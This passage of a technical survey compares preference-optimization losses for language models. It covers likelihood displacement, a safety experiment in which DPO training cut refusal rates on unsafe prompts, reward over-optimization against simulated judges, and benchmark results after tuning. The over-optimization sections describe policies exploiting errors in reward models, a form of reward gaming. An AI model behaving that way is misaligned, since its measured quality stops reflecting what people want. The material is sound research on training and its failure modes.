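In their explanation, a model uses a vector for each token to turn its internal state into token scores. Training on a pair moves the state along the difference between the two tokens' vectors, and other tokens gain if their vectors point in a similar direction. As a simplified example, if the vectors for "Yes", "No" and "Never" are the numbers 1, −1 and −2, the difference between "No" and "Never" is +1. A unit step in that direction changes the three scores by +1, −1 and −2, so "No" gains on "Never", but "Yes" gains on both.

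The same geometry can also be useful. In an example based on one by Song and colleagues, three responses start out equally likely and have positions 1, ½ and 0 on a line, from best to worst. The data contain only a preference for the middle response over the worst. Training until the scores of those two differ by 1 lowers the probability of the middle response from 33% to 24%, but raises that of the best one to 67%. Likelihood displacement helps here because the unseen response is better than both responses in the data, but a loss on the recorded pair can't determine whether that is the case.

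For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. If $H_w$ and $H_l$ are the sums of the model's internal vectors over the preferred and dispreferred responses, the score is $\langle H_w,H_l\rangle-\|H_w\|^2$. It has the same form as Yuan and colleagues' condition, with internal vectors in place of gradients. On subsets of 512 pairs from UltraFeedback, higher scores were associated with larger drops in the preferred responses' log-probabilities, and pairs with low scores produced increases. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict the drop.

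In their main experiment, which concerned safety, Razin and colleagues had two chat models each generate two answers to every unsafe prompt, and ranked refusals above other answers. Both answers were refusals for more than 70% of prompts. DPO training on these pairs reduced the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 74.4% to 33.4%, and that of Gemma-2B-IT from 80.5% to 54.8%. The data didn't reward helpfulness, so a trade-off between safety and helpfulness doesn't explain the drop.

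Training only on the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores raised the refusal rate instead. Keeping up to 15% also worked, but the refusal rate fell again when more of the data was kept. Such filtering has drawbacks, and Razin and colleagues think it is often unnecessary for general instruction following, where displacement may be benign.

### Remedies that add a term

Most proposed changes to the objective add a term that depends on something other than the margin. In the table, $u_w$ and $u_l$ are the log-ratios of the preferred and rejected responses, so the margin is $u_w-u_l$.

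| Method | Added term | What it limits |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised term | $-\log\pi(y_w)$ | Decline of the preferred response |
| DPOP | A penalty when $u_w<0$ | Decline of the preferred response below its reference probability |
| Cal-DPO | Squared distance of $u_w$ and $u_l$ from fixed targets | Shared decline or rise |
| PRO | A comparison of each labeled response with all unlabeled text | Large changes in either response |
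| HyPO | KL divergence on newly generated text | Drift on the policy's own responses |

In Razin and colleagues' safety experiment, adding a supervised term prevented the fall in refusals, but filtering raised the refusal rate more. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) also reports little decline in preferred responses when DPO includes a supervised term. It includes no run without the term, so the cause is uncertain.

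Cal-DPO, which Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Cal-DPO*, sets targets of $1/(2\beta)$ for $u_w$ and $-1/(2\beta)$ for $u_l$. Rewriting the two squared terms shows what they add:

$$\Big(u_w-\frac1{2\beta}\Big)^2+\Big(u_l+\frac1{2\beta}\Big)^2=\frac12\Big(\rho-\frac1\beta\Big)^2+\frac12(u_w+u_l)^2.$$

The first term on the right is the IPO loss, up to a constant factor. The second term penalizes the shared change, which margin losses do not. When Xiao and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Zephyr model on UltraFeedback, the preferred responses' average log-ratio fell below zero under DPO but stayed positive under Cal-DPO.

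A 2025 follow-up traces the problem to where DPO applies its regularization. Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, split the DPO loss into two parts. For a single pair, the split is

$$\log(1+e^{-x})=-\tfrac12x+\log\big(e^{x/2}+e^{-x/2}\big).$$

Minimizing the first part raises the margin. The second part is lowest at $x=0$, so it acts as a regularizer, and it stays the same if we swap the responses, so it needs no preference label. For the logistic loss, this split into a linear term and a penalty is exact at every margin, whereas the expansion around the reference is only local. The squared loss splits the same way, into $-2x$ and $x^2+1$.

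The regularizer needs no labels, so a developer could apply it to any pair of responses, but DPO applies it only to labeled pairs. Guo and colleagues prove that applying it to all possible responses would determine the absolute probabilities, if an optimum exists. That takes too much computation for text, so their method, PRO, combines all unlabeled responses into one "hyper response", whose probability is 1 minus the total for the labeled responses. The version for preference pairs compares each labeled response with the hyper response as if annotators were evenly split.

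For ordinary text, the labeled responses have tiny probabilities, so the hyper response has a probability close to 1 under both policies and a log-ratio close to zero. The added comparison therefore pulls each labeled response's log-ratio toward zero. This can prevent the labeled responses from all losing probability together, but it can't control which unlabeled text gains probability. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that PRO can't distinguish between responses within the hyper response and consider this a smaller problem.

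They trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on UltraFeedback and chose each method's best result over the same range of $\beta$. PRO's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 20.2%, compared with 18.4% for DPO, while the raw win rates were almost equal. On IFEval, a test of following explicit instructions, PRO scored 29.0% and DPO 19.2%. Since both methods use the logistic loss, these gains come from the added comparisons rather than from a different function of the margin.

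HyPO is the only method in the table that uses text generated by the current policy. Song and colleagues add a KL term to DPO and estimate its gradient from fresh samples, which need no labels. On the TL;DR summarization data, averaged over three runs, HyPO lowered the KL divergence from 44.9 to 27.1 for a 1.4-billion-parameter model and from 69.0 to 49.0 for a 2.8-billion-parameter model. Win rates rose from 42.2% to 46.4% and from 44.4% to 50.5%, respectively. Song and colleagues report one DPO setting per model size, so we can't tell how much of the gain a larger $\beta$ would have produced.

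Some remedies don't add a term to the loss. Filtering changes the data, and *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) replaces the KL regularizer and so changes the argument of the loss.

Training on fresh responses does not by itself prevent displacement. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) found a related problem in GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples several answers to a question and compares their rewards. Correct answers often gained very little probability or lost some. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) attributes the effect in agents that use search tools partly to incorrect responses whose internal representations resemble those of correct ones. The CHES score measures the same kind of similarity in preference pairs.

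## Controlled experiments with a simulated judge

Human preference data are a poor test of the theory's predictions, because nobody knows the annotators' true preferences. If policies trained with one loss score better with a different judge, the reason may be that the judge's preferences differ from the annotators'. In 2024, Tang and colleagues avoided this problem by using one model as both annotator and judge. They trained an 11-billion-parameter preference model on the summarization data from the previous section, relabeled the data with it, and then used it to judge the trained policies. Gao, Schulman and Hilton had introduced this kind of design for reinforcement learning from human feedback.

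### The experiment with six losses

The policies were T5 models, which use one network to process the input and another to generate the output. The paper's appendix twice calls them "large" but gives their size as 700 million parameters in one place and 110 million in another. In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), whose training setup Tang and colleagues followed, 110 million is the size of the *small* T5 model, so 700 million is probably correct, though both sizes were small even for 2024.

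Tang and colleagues trained policies with each of the six losses, at nine values of $\beta$ from 0.01 to 100 and at two learning rates. Each run lasted 20,000 steps with an evaluation every 2,000, which gives about 180 checkpoints per loss. At each checkpoint, the policy summarized 256 texts, and the preference model compared the results with the summaries of a fixed opponent. The opponent was hard to beat because it had been trained online on the preference model's judgments. Even the best checkpoints won at most about 15% of comparisons.

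The 256 texts came from the training set, so the test doesn't show how well the policies summarize new texts. Tang and colleagues also don't say whether they sampled each new label from the preference model's probabilities or always chose the more probable label. If they always chose the more probable one, every preference would be deterministic, and the logistic, exponential and Savage losses would have no finite optimum.

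### Win rate and KL divergence

For every loss, the win rate first rose as the policy moved away from its starting point, then fell as the KL divergence kept growing. Researchers call this decline *over-optimization*. It is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In RLHF, the usual explanation is that the policy exploits errors in the reward model, and an offline method's implicit reward can have similar errors.

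Tang and colleagues plotted win rate against KL divergence for each loss, pooling all values of $\beta$, learning rates and training steps. The six curves nearly coincided, with similar peaks at a similar KL divergence. In this experiment, the choice of loss therefore made little difference to judged quality if a developer could choose $\beta$ and the stopping time freely.

The test could have missed a modest difference between the loss functions. With 256 texts and a win rate near 12%, the standard error is about two percentage points if each comparison is scored as a win or a defeat. An increase from 12% to 14%, which is a sixth more wins, might therefore not be visible in the plot. The exponential loss peaked slightly higher than the others, but Tang and colleagues caution that the difference may not be statistically significant.

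The breakdown by $\beta$ shows that stopping time can partly substitute for regularization. In the DPO runs, the segments for neighboring values of $\beta$ joined smoothly into one curve, so a developer could reach the same KL divergence and win rate with different values of $\beta$ by training for different numbers of steps. But at $\beta=0.01$ the policy easily drifted past the peak, and at $\beta=100$ it stayed so close to the starting model that it had difficulty reaching the peak.

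### The best β for each loss

To find the best $\beta$ for each loss, Tang and colleagues scored every $\beta$ by the 90th percentile of its win rates during training, which is less sensitive than the maximum to a single unusually good checkpoint. They also recorded the median KL divergence during training. The table compares the results with the predictions from the local theory. The curvature predictions start from the best $\beta$ observed for the squared loss, about 1.

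| Loss | Best β predicted from curvature | Best β predicted from the right tail | Best β observed | Median KL at large β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared (IPO) | 1 (starting point) | 1 (starting point) | About 1 | Lowest |
| Truncated squared | 1 | About 1 | About 1 | Lowest |
| Exponential | 1 | Above 1 | About 10 | Highest |
| Logistic (DPO) | 2 | Above 1 | About 10 | Highest |
| Savage | 2 | Above 1 | About 10 | Highest |
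| Hinge (SLiC) | No prediction | Below the logistic loss's β | About 10 | In between |

DPO needed a larger $\beta$ than IPO, as both arguments predicted. The curvature ratio predicted a factor of 2, and the observed factor was about 10, but the grid was too coarse to measure it well. The best grid values were 1 for IPO and 10 for DPO, and the neighboring values were 0.5, 5 and 50. If the win rate has a single peak in $\beta$, the true optimum lies between 0.5 and 5 for IPO and between 5 and 50 for DPO, so the true factor could be anywhere from 1 to 100.

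The paper is also inconsistent about the best $\beta$ for DPO. In its discussion of the individual runs, $\beta\approx1$ is best for the logistic loss over the whole of training, while in the plot of peak performance the optimum is near 10. Both may be right, since the criteria differ, but by the first criterion DPO's best $\beta$ would be no larger than IPO's. The KL measurements are stronger evidence for the predicted direction because they don't depend on a noisy win rate. At the same large $\beta$, the squared loss kept the policy closer to its starting point than the logistic loss did.

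The factor of 2 applies only to nearly even splits, so a factor well above 2 would not be surprising. With unlimited data, matching IPO's margin requires a DPO $\beta$ 2.7 times as large as IPO's on a pair with a 90% majority and 4.7 times as large on a pair with a 99% majority. If all the labels agree, no value of $\beta$ matches.

The two arguments lead to different predictions for the exponential loss. This loss has the same curvature ratio as the squared loss, but it behaved like the logistic loss on both measures, as expected from its right tail. The curvature argument fails even when $\beta$ is large, because the squared loss pulls the scaled margin toward 1 at every $\beta$, and the expansion doesn't describe the exponential loss well near 1.

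The hinge loss results only partly support the right-tail argument. At large $\beta$, the hinge loss gave a lower KL divergence than the logistic loss, as predicted, but the best $\beta$ was in the same range for both losses.

At small $\beta$, the median KL divergence was almost the same for all six losses. The local theory predicts this because the optimizer, Adafactor, rescales gradients much as Adam does. Tang and colleagues instead attribute the similarity to the weak link between the dataset penalty and the KL divergence when regularization is weak, and both effects may contribute.

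### Human labels and a different judge

In a second test, Tang and colleagues trained on the original human labels. They used PaLM 2 to compare each policy's summaries with those of the supervised fine-tuned starting model on 2,000 texts. Nearly all the losses did best with $\beta$ between 0.1 and 1, and their peak win rates were similar. When $\beta$ was too large, the win rate dropped quickly. It must approach 50% as $\beta$ grows, because the policy stays almost identical to the starting model.

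The best values of $\beta$ were about a tenth of those in the first test, although the task was the same. The labels, the judge and the opponent had all changed, so the best $\beta$ from one setup is a poor guide to the best in another. The second test also didn't reproduce the gap between IPO and DPO, though a range that spans a factor of ten could easily hide a twofold difference.

Tang and colleagues then compared the losses directly, using one checkpoint per loss at $\beta=0.1$. Pairwise win rates ranged from 46% to 53%. Each loss's average win rate against the other five was as follows.

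| Loss | Average win rate against the other five |
|---|---|
| Squared (IPO) | 51.4% |
| Savage | 51.0% |
| Exponential | 50.4% |
| Logistic (DPO) | 48.6% |
| Hinge (SLiC) | 48.0% |
| Truncated squared | 47.6% |

A single comparison over 2,000 texts has a standard error of about 1.1 points, so sampling of the texts alone doesn't easily explain the widest gaps. The squared loss beat the truncated squared loss 53% of the time, and the two differ only in that the squared loss pushes scaled margins above 1 back down. That push may help, but with one checkpoint per loss, ordinary variation between training runs could produce the same gap. The shared $\beta$ also gives the losses different regularization strengths. Tang and colleagues conclude that the losses perform about equally well and that choosing the right $\beta$ matters more.

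### DPO, IPO and SLiC at three model sizes

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, studied over-optimization in larger models and without relabeling the data. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 human comparisons of summaries. They tested three losses and seven values of $\beta$ at each size, for a total of 63 configurations. GPT-4 Turbo compared the models' summaries of 256 held-out posts with the summaries in the dataset.

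The win rate again rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew, for all three losses. Each run passed through the data only once, so the decline doesn't require repeated training on the same pairs. In the 6.9-billion-parameter runs with weak regularization, most policies did best within the first quarter of the data, or about 23,000 pairs, and then got worse while their KL divergence kept rising. Tang and colleagues trained for 20,000 steps, which is about seven passes through a dataset of this size if they used the batch size of 32 listed in their appendix. Such long training may partly explain why their best values of $\beta$ were so high.

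DPO and SLiC performed similarly. IPO generally ended at a lower KL divergence for the same $\beta$ and seemed less prone to over-optimization, with little or none in the largest model. Rafailov and colleagues connect this to Azar and colleagues' argument that DPO doesn't enforce its KL constraint effectively. But the curvature ratio and the right tail both predict that IPO will regularize more strongly at the same $\beta$. If IPO's runs never reach the KL divergence at which DPO's win rate declines, they can't show whether IPO's would decline there too. A real advantage would appear as a higher win rate at the same KL divergence, and Tang and colleagues found almost no difference between losses in that comparison.

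Model size had a clearer effect. At the same $\beta$, the 1-billion-parameter model reached much higher KL divergences than the larger ones, performed worse and began to over-optimize almost immediately, whichever loss it used. The effect may not change steadily with size, however. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) used the same family of models for reinforcement learning without a reference policy, and the 6.9-billion-parameter model behaved more like the 1-billion-parameter model than like the one in between. With a KL penalty, training stayed stable at the same learning rate.

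Rafailov and colleagues also fitted a formula to their curves, which Gao and colleagues had found for RLHF:

$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\log d),\qquad d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\pi_{\text{ref}})}.$$

Here $R$ measures quality, and $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants. $R$ peaks at $d=e^{a/b-1}$ and returns to zero at $d=e^{a/b}$, where the KL divergence is $e^2\approx7.4$ times its value at the peak. This formula had half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in $d$ fit about as well. The data therefore support a hump-shaped curve in the square root of the KL divergence, but they don't favor this formula for it.

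The usual training statistics did little to predict the decline. For DPO and SLiC, the loss and the implicit reward's accuracy in ranking pairs had little relation to the win rate. For IPO, accuracy had a weak positive relation to the win rate, but only because larger models scored better on both, and the relation disappeared within any one model size. A developer who picks a checkpoint by its ranking accuracy may therefore pick one well past the peak win rate.

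Summary length explains part of what the policies learned, but not the decline in win rate. Annotators often favor longer answers, so a policy can learn to write longer answers instead of better ones. Length predicted the implicit reward best in the smallest model and in runs with tight KL budgets. Adding a length penalty to the DPO objective changed the curve of win rate against KL divergence, but the policy still over-optimized.

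### Evidence from larger and newer models

Rafailov and colleagues lacked the computing resources to go beyond 6.9 billion parameters. They saw the same hump with DPO and SLiC in Gemma 2 2B on Anthropic's dialogue data, so it isn't specific to Pythia or to summarization. In *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Shi, Land and colleagues (2024) tested DPO, IPO and a hinge loss on Cohere's Command R models with 7 and 35 billion parameters, using six hyperparameter values for each method. They used a reward model that had not supplied the training labels to score the models' answers to 433 prompts against those of other chatbots.

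They measured how likely the models made the preferred and rejected responses instead of the KL divergence. The best results came at intermediate likelihoods. When the gap between the two likelihoods became too large, the estimated probability of beating the other chatbot fell, especially for DPO and IPO after 1,000 steps, about halfway through the 62,600 training pairs from UltraFeedback. A quadratic curve fitted to this probability against the preferred response's likelihood had about 24% less error than a straight line for the smaller model and 26% less for the larger. Over-optimization therefore persists at 35 billion parameters, and IPO's finite target doesn't prevent it at every setting.

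The losses did differ in how the text changed. Under DPO and IPO, the entropy of the ten likeliest next tokens first rose and then fell, often reversing at about the same time as answer quality. Under the hinge loss, the entropy kept rising while the total probability of those ten tokens shrank, so the output became more random. Shi and colleagues suggest that differences in regularization may be responsible. Their hinge loss has no reference policy inside the margin, averages log-probabilities over tokens and adds a separate term for the preferred response, so the contrast can't be attributed to the shape of the loss alone.

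Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) also used a simulated judge in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*. They relabeled the summarization data with a reward model and trained Llama 3.2 3B for two epochs, with three random seeds. At $\beta=0.01$, DPO and most of its regularized variants reached their best win rate after 30% to 40% of the data, then declined as the KL divergence grew. Among the earlier methods, only a variant with a chi-squared regularizer avoided this decline. The experiment confirms the rise and fall in win rate in a newer model, but it doesn't repeat the comparison of six losses.

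### Explanations for the decline

One explanation for over-optimization is that the curvature of the logistic loss approaches zero as the margins grow, so the regularization fades. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) attributes this explanation to the work that introduced TR-DPO, a variant that updates the reference policy during training. The second derivative of the loss falls from 0.25 at $x=0$ to 0.007 at $x=5$. But fading curvature can be only part of the cause, because IPO also over-optimized in the Pythia and Command R experiments, and its squared loss has the same curvature at every margin.

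Missing data is a cause that all the margin losses share. Rafailov and colleagues illustrate it with a small recurrent network that learns to choose a path through a tree, one branch at a time, much as a language model chooses tokens. They first trained it on three example paths and then on a single preference between two of them. DPO, IPO and SLiC moved a large share of the probability to paths outside the preference data at each of three values of $\beta$. For DPO, the paths that gained varied between repetitions, as expected if the loss does not determine which paths gain. Training on a single preference exaggerates the problem.

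Nguyen and colleagues focus on the mismatch between the dataset penalty and the KL divergence. In an example with four possible responses, the gradients of the two pointed in nearly the same direction when regularization was strong. When it was weak, they diverged and could even point in opposing directions. Their remedy multiplies the loss on each pair by

$$w=\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)}\cdot\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}.$$

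This is importance sampling, which reweights old data to imitate samples from the current policy. If the reference policy produced both responses independently, the weighted penalty has a gradient proportional to that of the KL divergence. The weights can become extremely large, so Nguyen and colleagues cap them.

The weighting also slows training over time, which may explain much of its success. When training has halved the probability of both responses, the pair's weight falls to a quarter of its initial value. DPO usually makes both responses less likely, so the weights shrink as training proceeds. At $\beta=0.01$, the policy settled at a KL divergence of about 30 and didn't over-optimize. A developer could get part of this benefit by stopping ordinary DPO early. Stopping early doesn't explain the results at $\beta=0.1$, where the weighted method moved further from the reference policy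 than the other methods and still had the highest win rate.

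## Benchmark comparisons after tuning

Most of the controlled experiments trained models to summarize short posts. Developers usually compare preference methods on broader benchmarks such as AlpacaEval 2, where many papers report a gain of several points for a new loss. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2026) tested how much of these gains remains after a similar search for each method's best settings.

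### DPO and IPO under one tuning procedure

The comparison covered eight methods. Each run started from a supervised fine-tuned model, and each method was tried with at least six values of $\beta$ and, in most cases, four learning rates. The summarization runs used Llama 3.2 3B, and the UltraFeedback runs used Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. The math runs used two Qwen 2.5 models and needed no judge, because a program can check the final answer.

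Of the eight methods, only DPO and IPO apply a convex loss to the margin alone, with the margin measured against a reference policy. The table gives their best results. MT-Bench is a set of two-turn conversations that a judge scores from 1 to 10. The math score is the average accuracy on six tests.

| Model and test | DPO | IPO |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B, summarization win rate | 91.2% | 91.4% |
| Llama 3B, AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 11.4% | 11.2% |
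| Llama 3B, MT-Bench | 3.81 | 3.71 |
| Llama 8B, AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 26.8% | 28.2% |
| Llama 8B, Arena-Hard | 19.0% | 19.1% |
| Llama 8B, MT-Bench | 5.31 | 5.22 |
| Qwen 7B, math | 30.2% | 30.0% |
| Qwen 14B, math | 32.8% | 32.3% |

In the summarization test, GPT-4o preferred DPO's summary to the reference summary for 456 of 500 posts, and IPO's for 457. Each win rate has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points. If the two rates are independent, the 95% interval for IPO's advantage runs from −3.3 to +3.7 points. A three-point advantage would still matter, because it would remove a third of the cases in which DPO failed to win.

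The largest gap in win rate is 1.4 points, in IPO's favor, on AlpacaEval 2 at 8B. IPO's score alone has a standard error of 0.8 points, so this gap is also within the noise. On Mistral 7B, IPO had the highest length-controlled win rate of all eight methods, at 24.5%. DPO was slightly ahead on both math models.

### The tuned values of β

The search also tests the local theory, which predicts that DPO needs about twice IPO's $\beta$. Gorbatovski and colleagues write the IPO loss with a target margin of $1/(2\beta)$, so the table doubles their IPO $\beta$ values to match Tang and colleagues' convention.

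| Model and data | Best β, DPO | Best β, IPO | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B, summarization | 0.05 | 0.01 | 5 |
| Llama 3B, UltraFeedback | 0.01 | 0.002 | 5 |
| Llama 8B, UltraFeedback | 0.003 | 0.002 | 1.5 |
| Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback | 0.005 | 0.002 | 2.5 |
| Qwen 7B, math | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Qwen 14B, math | 0.05 | 0.01 | 5 |

The geometric mean of the ratios is 2.8, which agrees well with the theoretical values of 2 for nearly even preferences and 2.7 for 90% majorities. This agreement is partly luck, because neighboring values in the search differ by a factor of up to five and the scores used to choose between them are noisy.

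The small values of $\beta$ may explain why the two losses performed so similarly on UltraFeedback. For the 8B model, a scaled margin of 1 corresponds to an unscaled margin of 333 for DPO and 500 for IPO. At an unscaled margin of 50, the gradient of DPO's logistic loss is still 93% of its initial size, and that of IPO's squared loss is 90%. If most margins stayed in that range, both losses were nearly linear throughout training and would have produced similar models. Qwen 7B is a better test of the loss shape because both methods did best at $\beta=0.1$, where the squared loss penalizes margins above 10, but their scores still differ by only 0.2 points.

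A fixed $\beta$ can make a method look much worse than it is. ORPO and ASFT, two of the other methods, originally had no $\beta$, which amounts to setting it to 1. Tuning it raised ORPO's summarization win rate by 7.0 points and ASFT's by 43.4, so ASFT's gap behind ORPO shrank from about 39 points to 3.

### Scoring responses together or separately

The largest differences in the study depend on how a loss combines the two responses. DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO are *pairwise* methods, which score each response and apply the loss to the difference between the scores. Gorbatovski and colleagues call APO-Zero, NCA, Cal-DPO and ASFT *pointwise* methods, which use separate terms to raise the preferred response's score and lower the rejected one's.

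| Method | Type | Score for each response | Summarization, 3B | AlpacaEval 2, 3B | AlpacaEval 2, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Pairwise | Log-ratio to reference | 91.2% | 11.4% | 26.8% |
| IPO | Pairwise | Log-ratio to reference | 91.4% | 11.2% | 28.2% |
| SimPO | Pairwise | Log-probability per token | 91.6% | 10.6% | 27.7% |
| ORPO | Pairwise | Log-odds, length-normalized | 90.2% | 10.7% | 28.3% |
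| APO-Zero | Pointwise | Log-ratio to reference | 92.6% | 10.4% | 23.2% |
| NCA | Pointwise | Log-ratio to reference | 91.8% | 10.3% | 23.2% |
| Cal-DPO | Pointwise | Log-ratio to reference | 91.4% | 10.6% | 23.2% |
| ASFT | Pointwise | Log-odds, length-normalized | 87.2% | 10.6% | 20.8% |

At 8B, every pairwise method beat every pointwise one, and the group averages differed by 5.1 points. The four pairwise methods were within 1.5 points of one another. Every pairwise method also beat every pointwise one on Mistral 7B, but the two groups differed little at 3B.

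The comparison between ORPO and ASFT is especially informative because both use the same score. At 8B, they differ by 7.4 points. Gorbatovski and colleagues made two more such comparisons on the math problems, using scores from other methods. On Qwen 14B, the pairwise version led by 2.4 points with one score and 0.9 with the other. On Qwen 7B, both leads were at most 0.3 points.

They checked the grouping with a permutation test, which compares the group averages for all 70 ways to divide the eight methods into two groups of four. The p-value is the fraction of divisions with a difference at least as large as the observed one. At 8B, the observed division gave the largest difference on all four measures (both AlpacaEval win rates, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench), so the p-value is 1/70, or 0.014, the smallest this test can give however wide the gap. At 3B, the p-values ranged from 0.014 to 0.44.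 The test treats the eight methods as interchangeable and doesn't account for variation between training runs. The four measures also aren't independent evidence, since they come from the same models.

Cal-DPO doesn't fit neatly into the pointwise group, because its squared terms amount to an IPO loss plus a penalty on the shared change in both responses. At the tuned $\beta$ of 0.0003, these terms start with gradients thousands of times larger than those of its DPO term, so Cal-DPO is essentially IPO with that penalty and a larger target margin. It scored 5 points below IPO at 8B, which suggests that the penalty lowers performance, though the methods also differ in target margin and learning rate.

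### The explanation from prompt bias

Gorbatovski and colleagues attribute the gap to *prompt bias*, the average score that a model gives to the responses for a prompt. Suppose a model gives the preferred response a score of 3 and the rejected one a score of 1. The pair is already in the right order. The logistic loss on the difference raises the first score and lowers the second with equal strength, 0.12 each, so it doesn't push the average in either direction. ASFT's loss, with $\beta=1$, is

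$$-\log\sigma(r_w)-\log\sigma(-r_l),$$

where $r_w$ and $r_l$ are the two scores. It raises the preferred score with a strength of 0.05 and lowers the rejected one with a strength of 0.73. Most of the gradient therefore lowers the prompt's average score. The two pushes balance only when the scores are centered on zero, for instance at 1 and −1.

According to this explanation, removing the bias uses up capacity that the model could otherwise use to rank difficult pairs. A small model on a hard task can't do either well, and a model on an easy task has enough capacity for both, so the gap should appear only at intermediate difficulty.

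Gorbatovski and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulation. They trained tiny networks with one to eight hidden units to rank pairs of numbers, and in one condition they added a constant to both numbers for half of the prompts. All the losses reached the same accuracy without the constant, but when it was added, the pairwise losses did better at three hidden units. The results overlapped at one unit and converged above four. These are averages over 1,000 runs, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. In the trained 8B models, prompt bias was also higher for the pairwise methods, but the 3B results were mixed.

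It is less clear whether capacity limits an 8-billion-parameter model in the same way. Such a model sees each preference pair only once, so the number of training steps may limit it more. Another possible explanation is that pointwise losses resist a fall in both responses' probabilities, and Razin and colleagues think such a fall may be benign in general instruction following. At 8B, DPO and IPO did best at the highest learning rate in the search, and APO-Zero, NCA and Cal-DPO did best at the lowest, so a wider search could improve either group.

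### What remains open for margin losses

The study includes only two of the six losses that Tang and colleagues listed. It omits the hinge, exponential, truncated squared and Savage losses, so it can't show whether they also match DPO after tuning. It does compare a loss that always pushes the reward margin up (DPO) with one that pushes it back down once it passes a target (IPO). SimPO, ORPO and ASFT average log-probabilities over tokens and the other five methods don't, so differences between these two sets also reflect length normalization. All the instruction-following results depend on language models as judges.

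Gorbatovski and colleagues chose the best AlpacaEval configuration by its score on AlpacaEval itself, which favors lucky results. At 8B, they tried 18 main configurations each for DPO and IPO but only seven for SimPO, all with a single learning rate. If all of a method's configurations were equally good and each score had independent noise of 0.8 points, the best of seven scores would exceed the true value by 1.1 points on average, and the best of 18 by 1.5.

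### How a baseline creates a gap

Papers that propose a new loss often report larger differences. *AMaPO* (Deng, Feng and Lei, 2025) adds a margin to SimPO's loss, and the margin is larger for pairs the model ranks poorly relative to the rest of the batch. *SimPER* (Xiao, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) uses a loss without hyperparameters that raises the geometric mean of the preferred response's token probabilities and lowers that of the rejected response. Both papers report large gains over DPO and IPO after thorough tuning of every baseline.

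The two papers list different learning rates for that tuning, but their 48 AlpacaEval 2 scores for six baseline methods on four models are identical. Separate tuning would almost certainly have produced some differences, so at least one paper probably took its scores from earlier work. Kim and colleagues also used the DPO score on Mistral 7B, 15.1%, as the baseline for their Bregman loss.

The table compares these length-controlled scores on Mistral 7B with those from Gorbatovski and colleagues' search.

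| Method on Mistral 7B | AMaPO and SimPER papers | Gorbatovski and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 8.4% | 6.9% |
| IPO | 11.8% | 24.5% |
| SimPO | 21.5% | 23.1% |
| SimPER | 22.4% | – |
| AMaPO | 24.3% | – |

In the AMaPO paper, AMaPO leads IPO by 12.5 points, but the other group's IPO model scored slightly higher than AMaPO despite starting from a weaker model. SimPO's score barely differs between the two columns. A likely reason is the range of $\beta$ values searched. The AMaPO and SimPER papers list 0.01 as the smallest $\beta$ for both IPO and DPO. In the larger search, the best value for IPO was a tenth of that, and the best values for DPO were half of that on Mistral and about a third at 8B.

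This comparison is inexact because the supervised models, sampling temperatures and software differed. If one program averaged IPO's log-probabilities over tokens, its $\beta$ values would also be on a different scale. Even so, a 12.5-point lead over IPO is poor evidence for a new loss if another search can raise IPO's score by about as much.

Deng and colleagues note that the learning rate can strongly affect AMaPO's results and recommend a slightly higher one than for SimPO. The evidence for the adaptive margin itself is mixed. On Llama 3 8B Base, removing parts of the margin's design lowered the length-controlled win rate, but on the Instruct version three of the four reduced designs beat the full one.

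SimPER's results also conflict with the finding about pointwise losses. Its loss has a separate term for each response, yet SimPER beat SimPO on all four models in Xiao and colleagues' comparison. Resolving this conflict would require an experiment that searches equally wide ranges of learning rates for both methods.

Both papers include SLiC, which scored below DPO on all four models. However, Xiao and colleagues give the original SLiC loss instead of the normalized hinge, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the hinge's shape.

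*RainbowPO* (Zhao, Winata and colleagues, 2024) compares the logistic loss (DPO) and the squared loss (IPO) more directly, tuning each separately on Llama 3 8B Instruct. After three passes through the data, IPO's length-controlled win rate was 2.35 points below DPO's with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, but 0.35 points above it with Llama 3 70B. After one pass, IPO trailed by about three points with both judges. These results somewhat favor DPO, but further tuning of DPO raised its three-pass score by 1.8 points, so the gap between the methods is not much larger than the effect of tuning.

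SimPO's lead over DPO in the same paper also shrank, from 10.0 points after one pass to 4.8 after three passes and further tuning. Changing how the learning rate rises at the start of training added another 1.1 points to one of Zhao and colleagues' combined methods, with its loss unchanged.

### The smallest detectable difference

A comparison with too few prompts can miss a real difference. The true difference must be about 2.8 times its standard error for a test at the usual 5% significance level to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The table applies this rule to several tests, treating the two models' scores as independent in all but the direct comparison.

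| Test | Standard error of the difference | Smallest detectable difference |
|---|---|---|
| 100 prompts, win rates near 50% | 7.1 points | 20 points |
| 256 prompts, win rates near 12% | 2.9 points | 8 points |
| 500 prompts, win rates near 91% | 1.8 points | 5 points |
| 805 AlpacaEval prompts, length-controlled | 1.1 points | 3.2 points |
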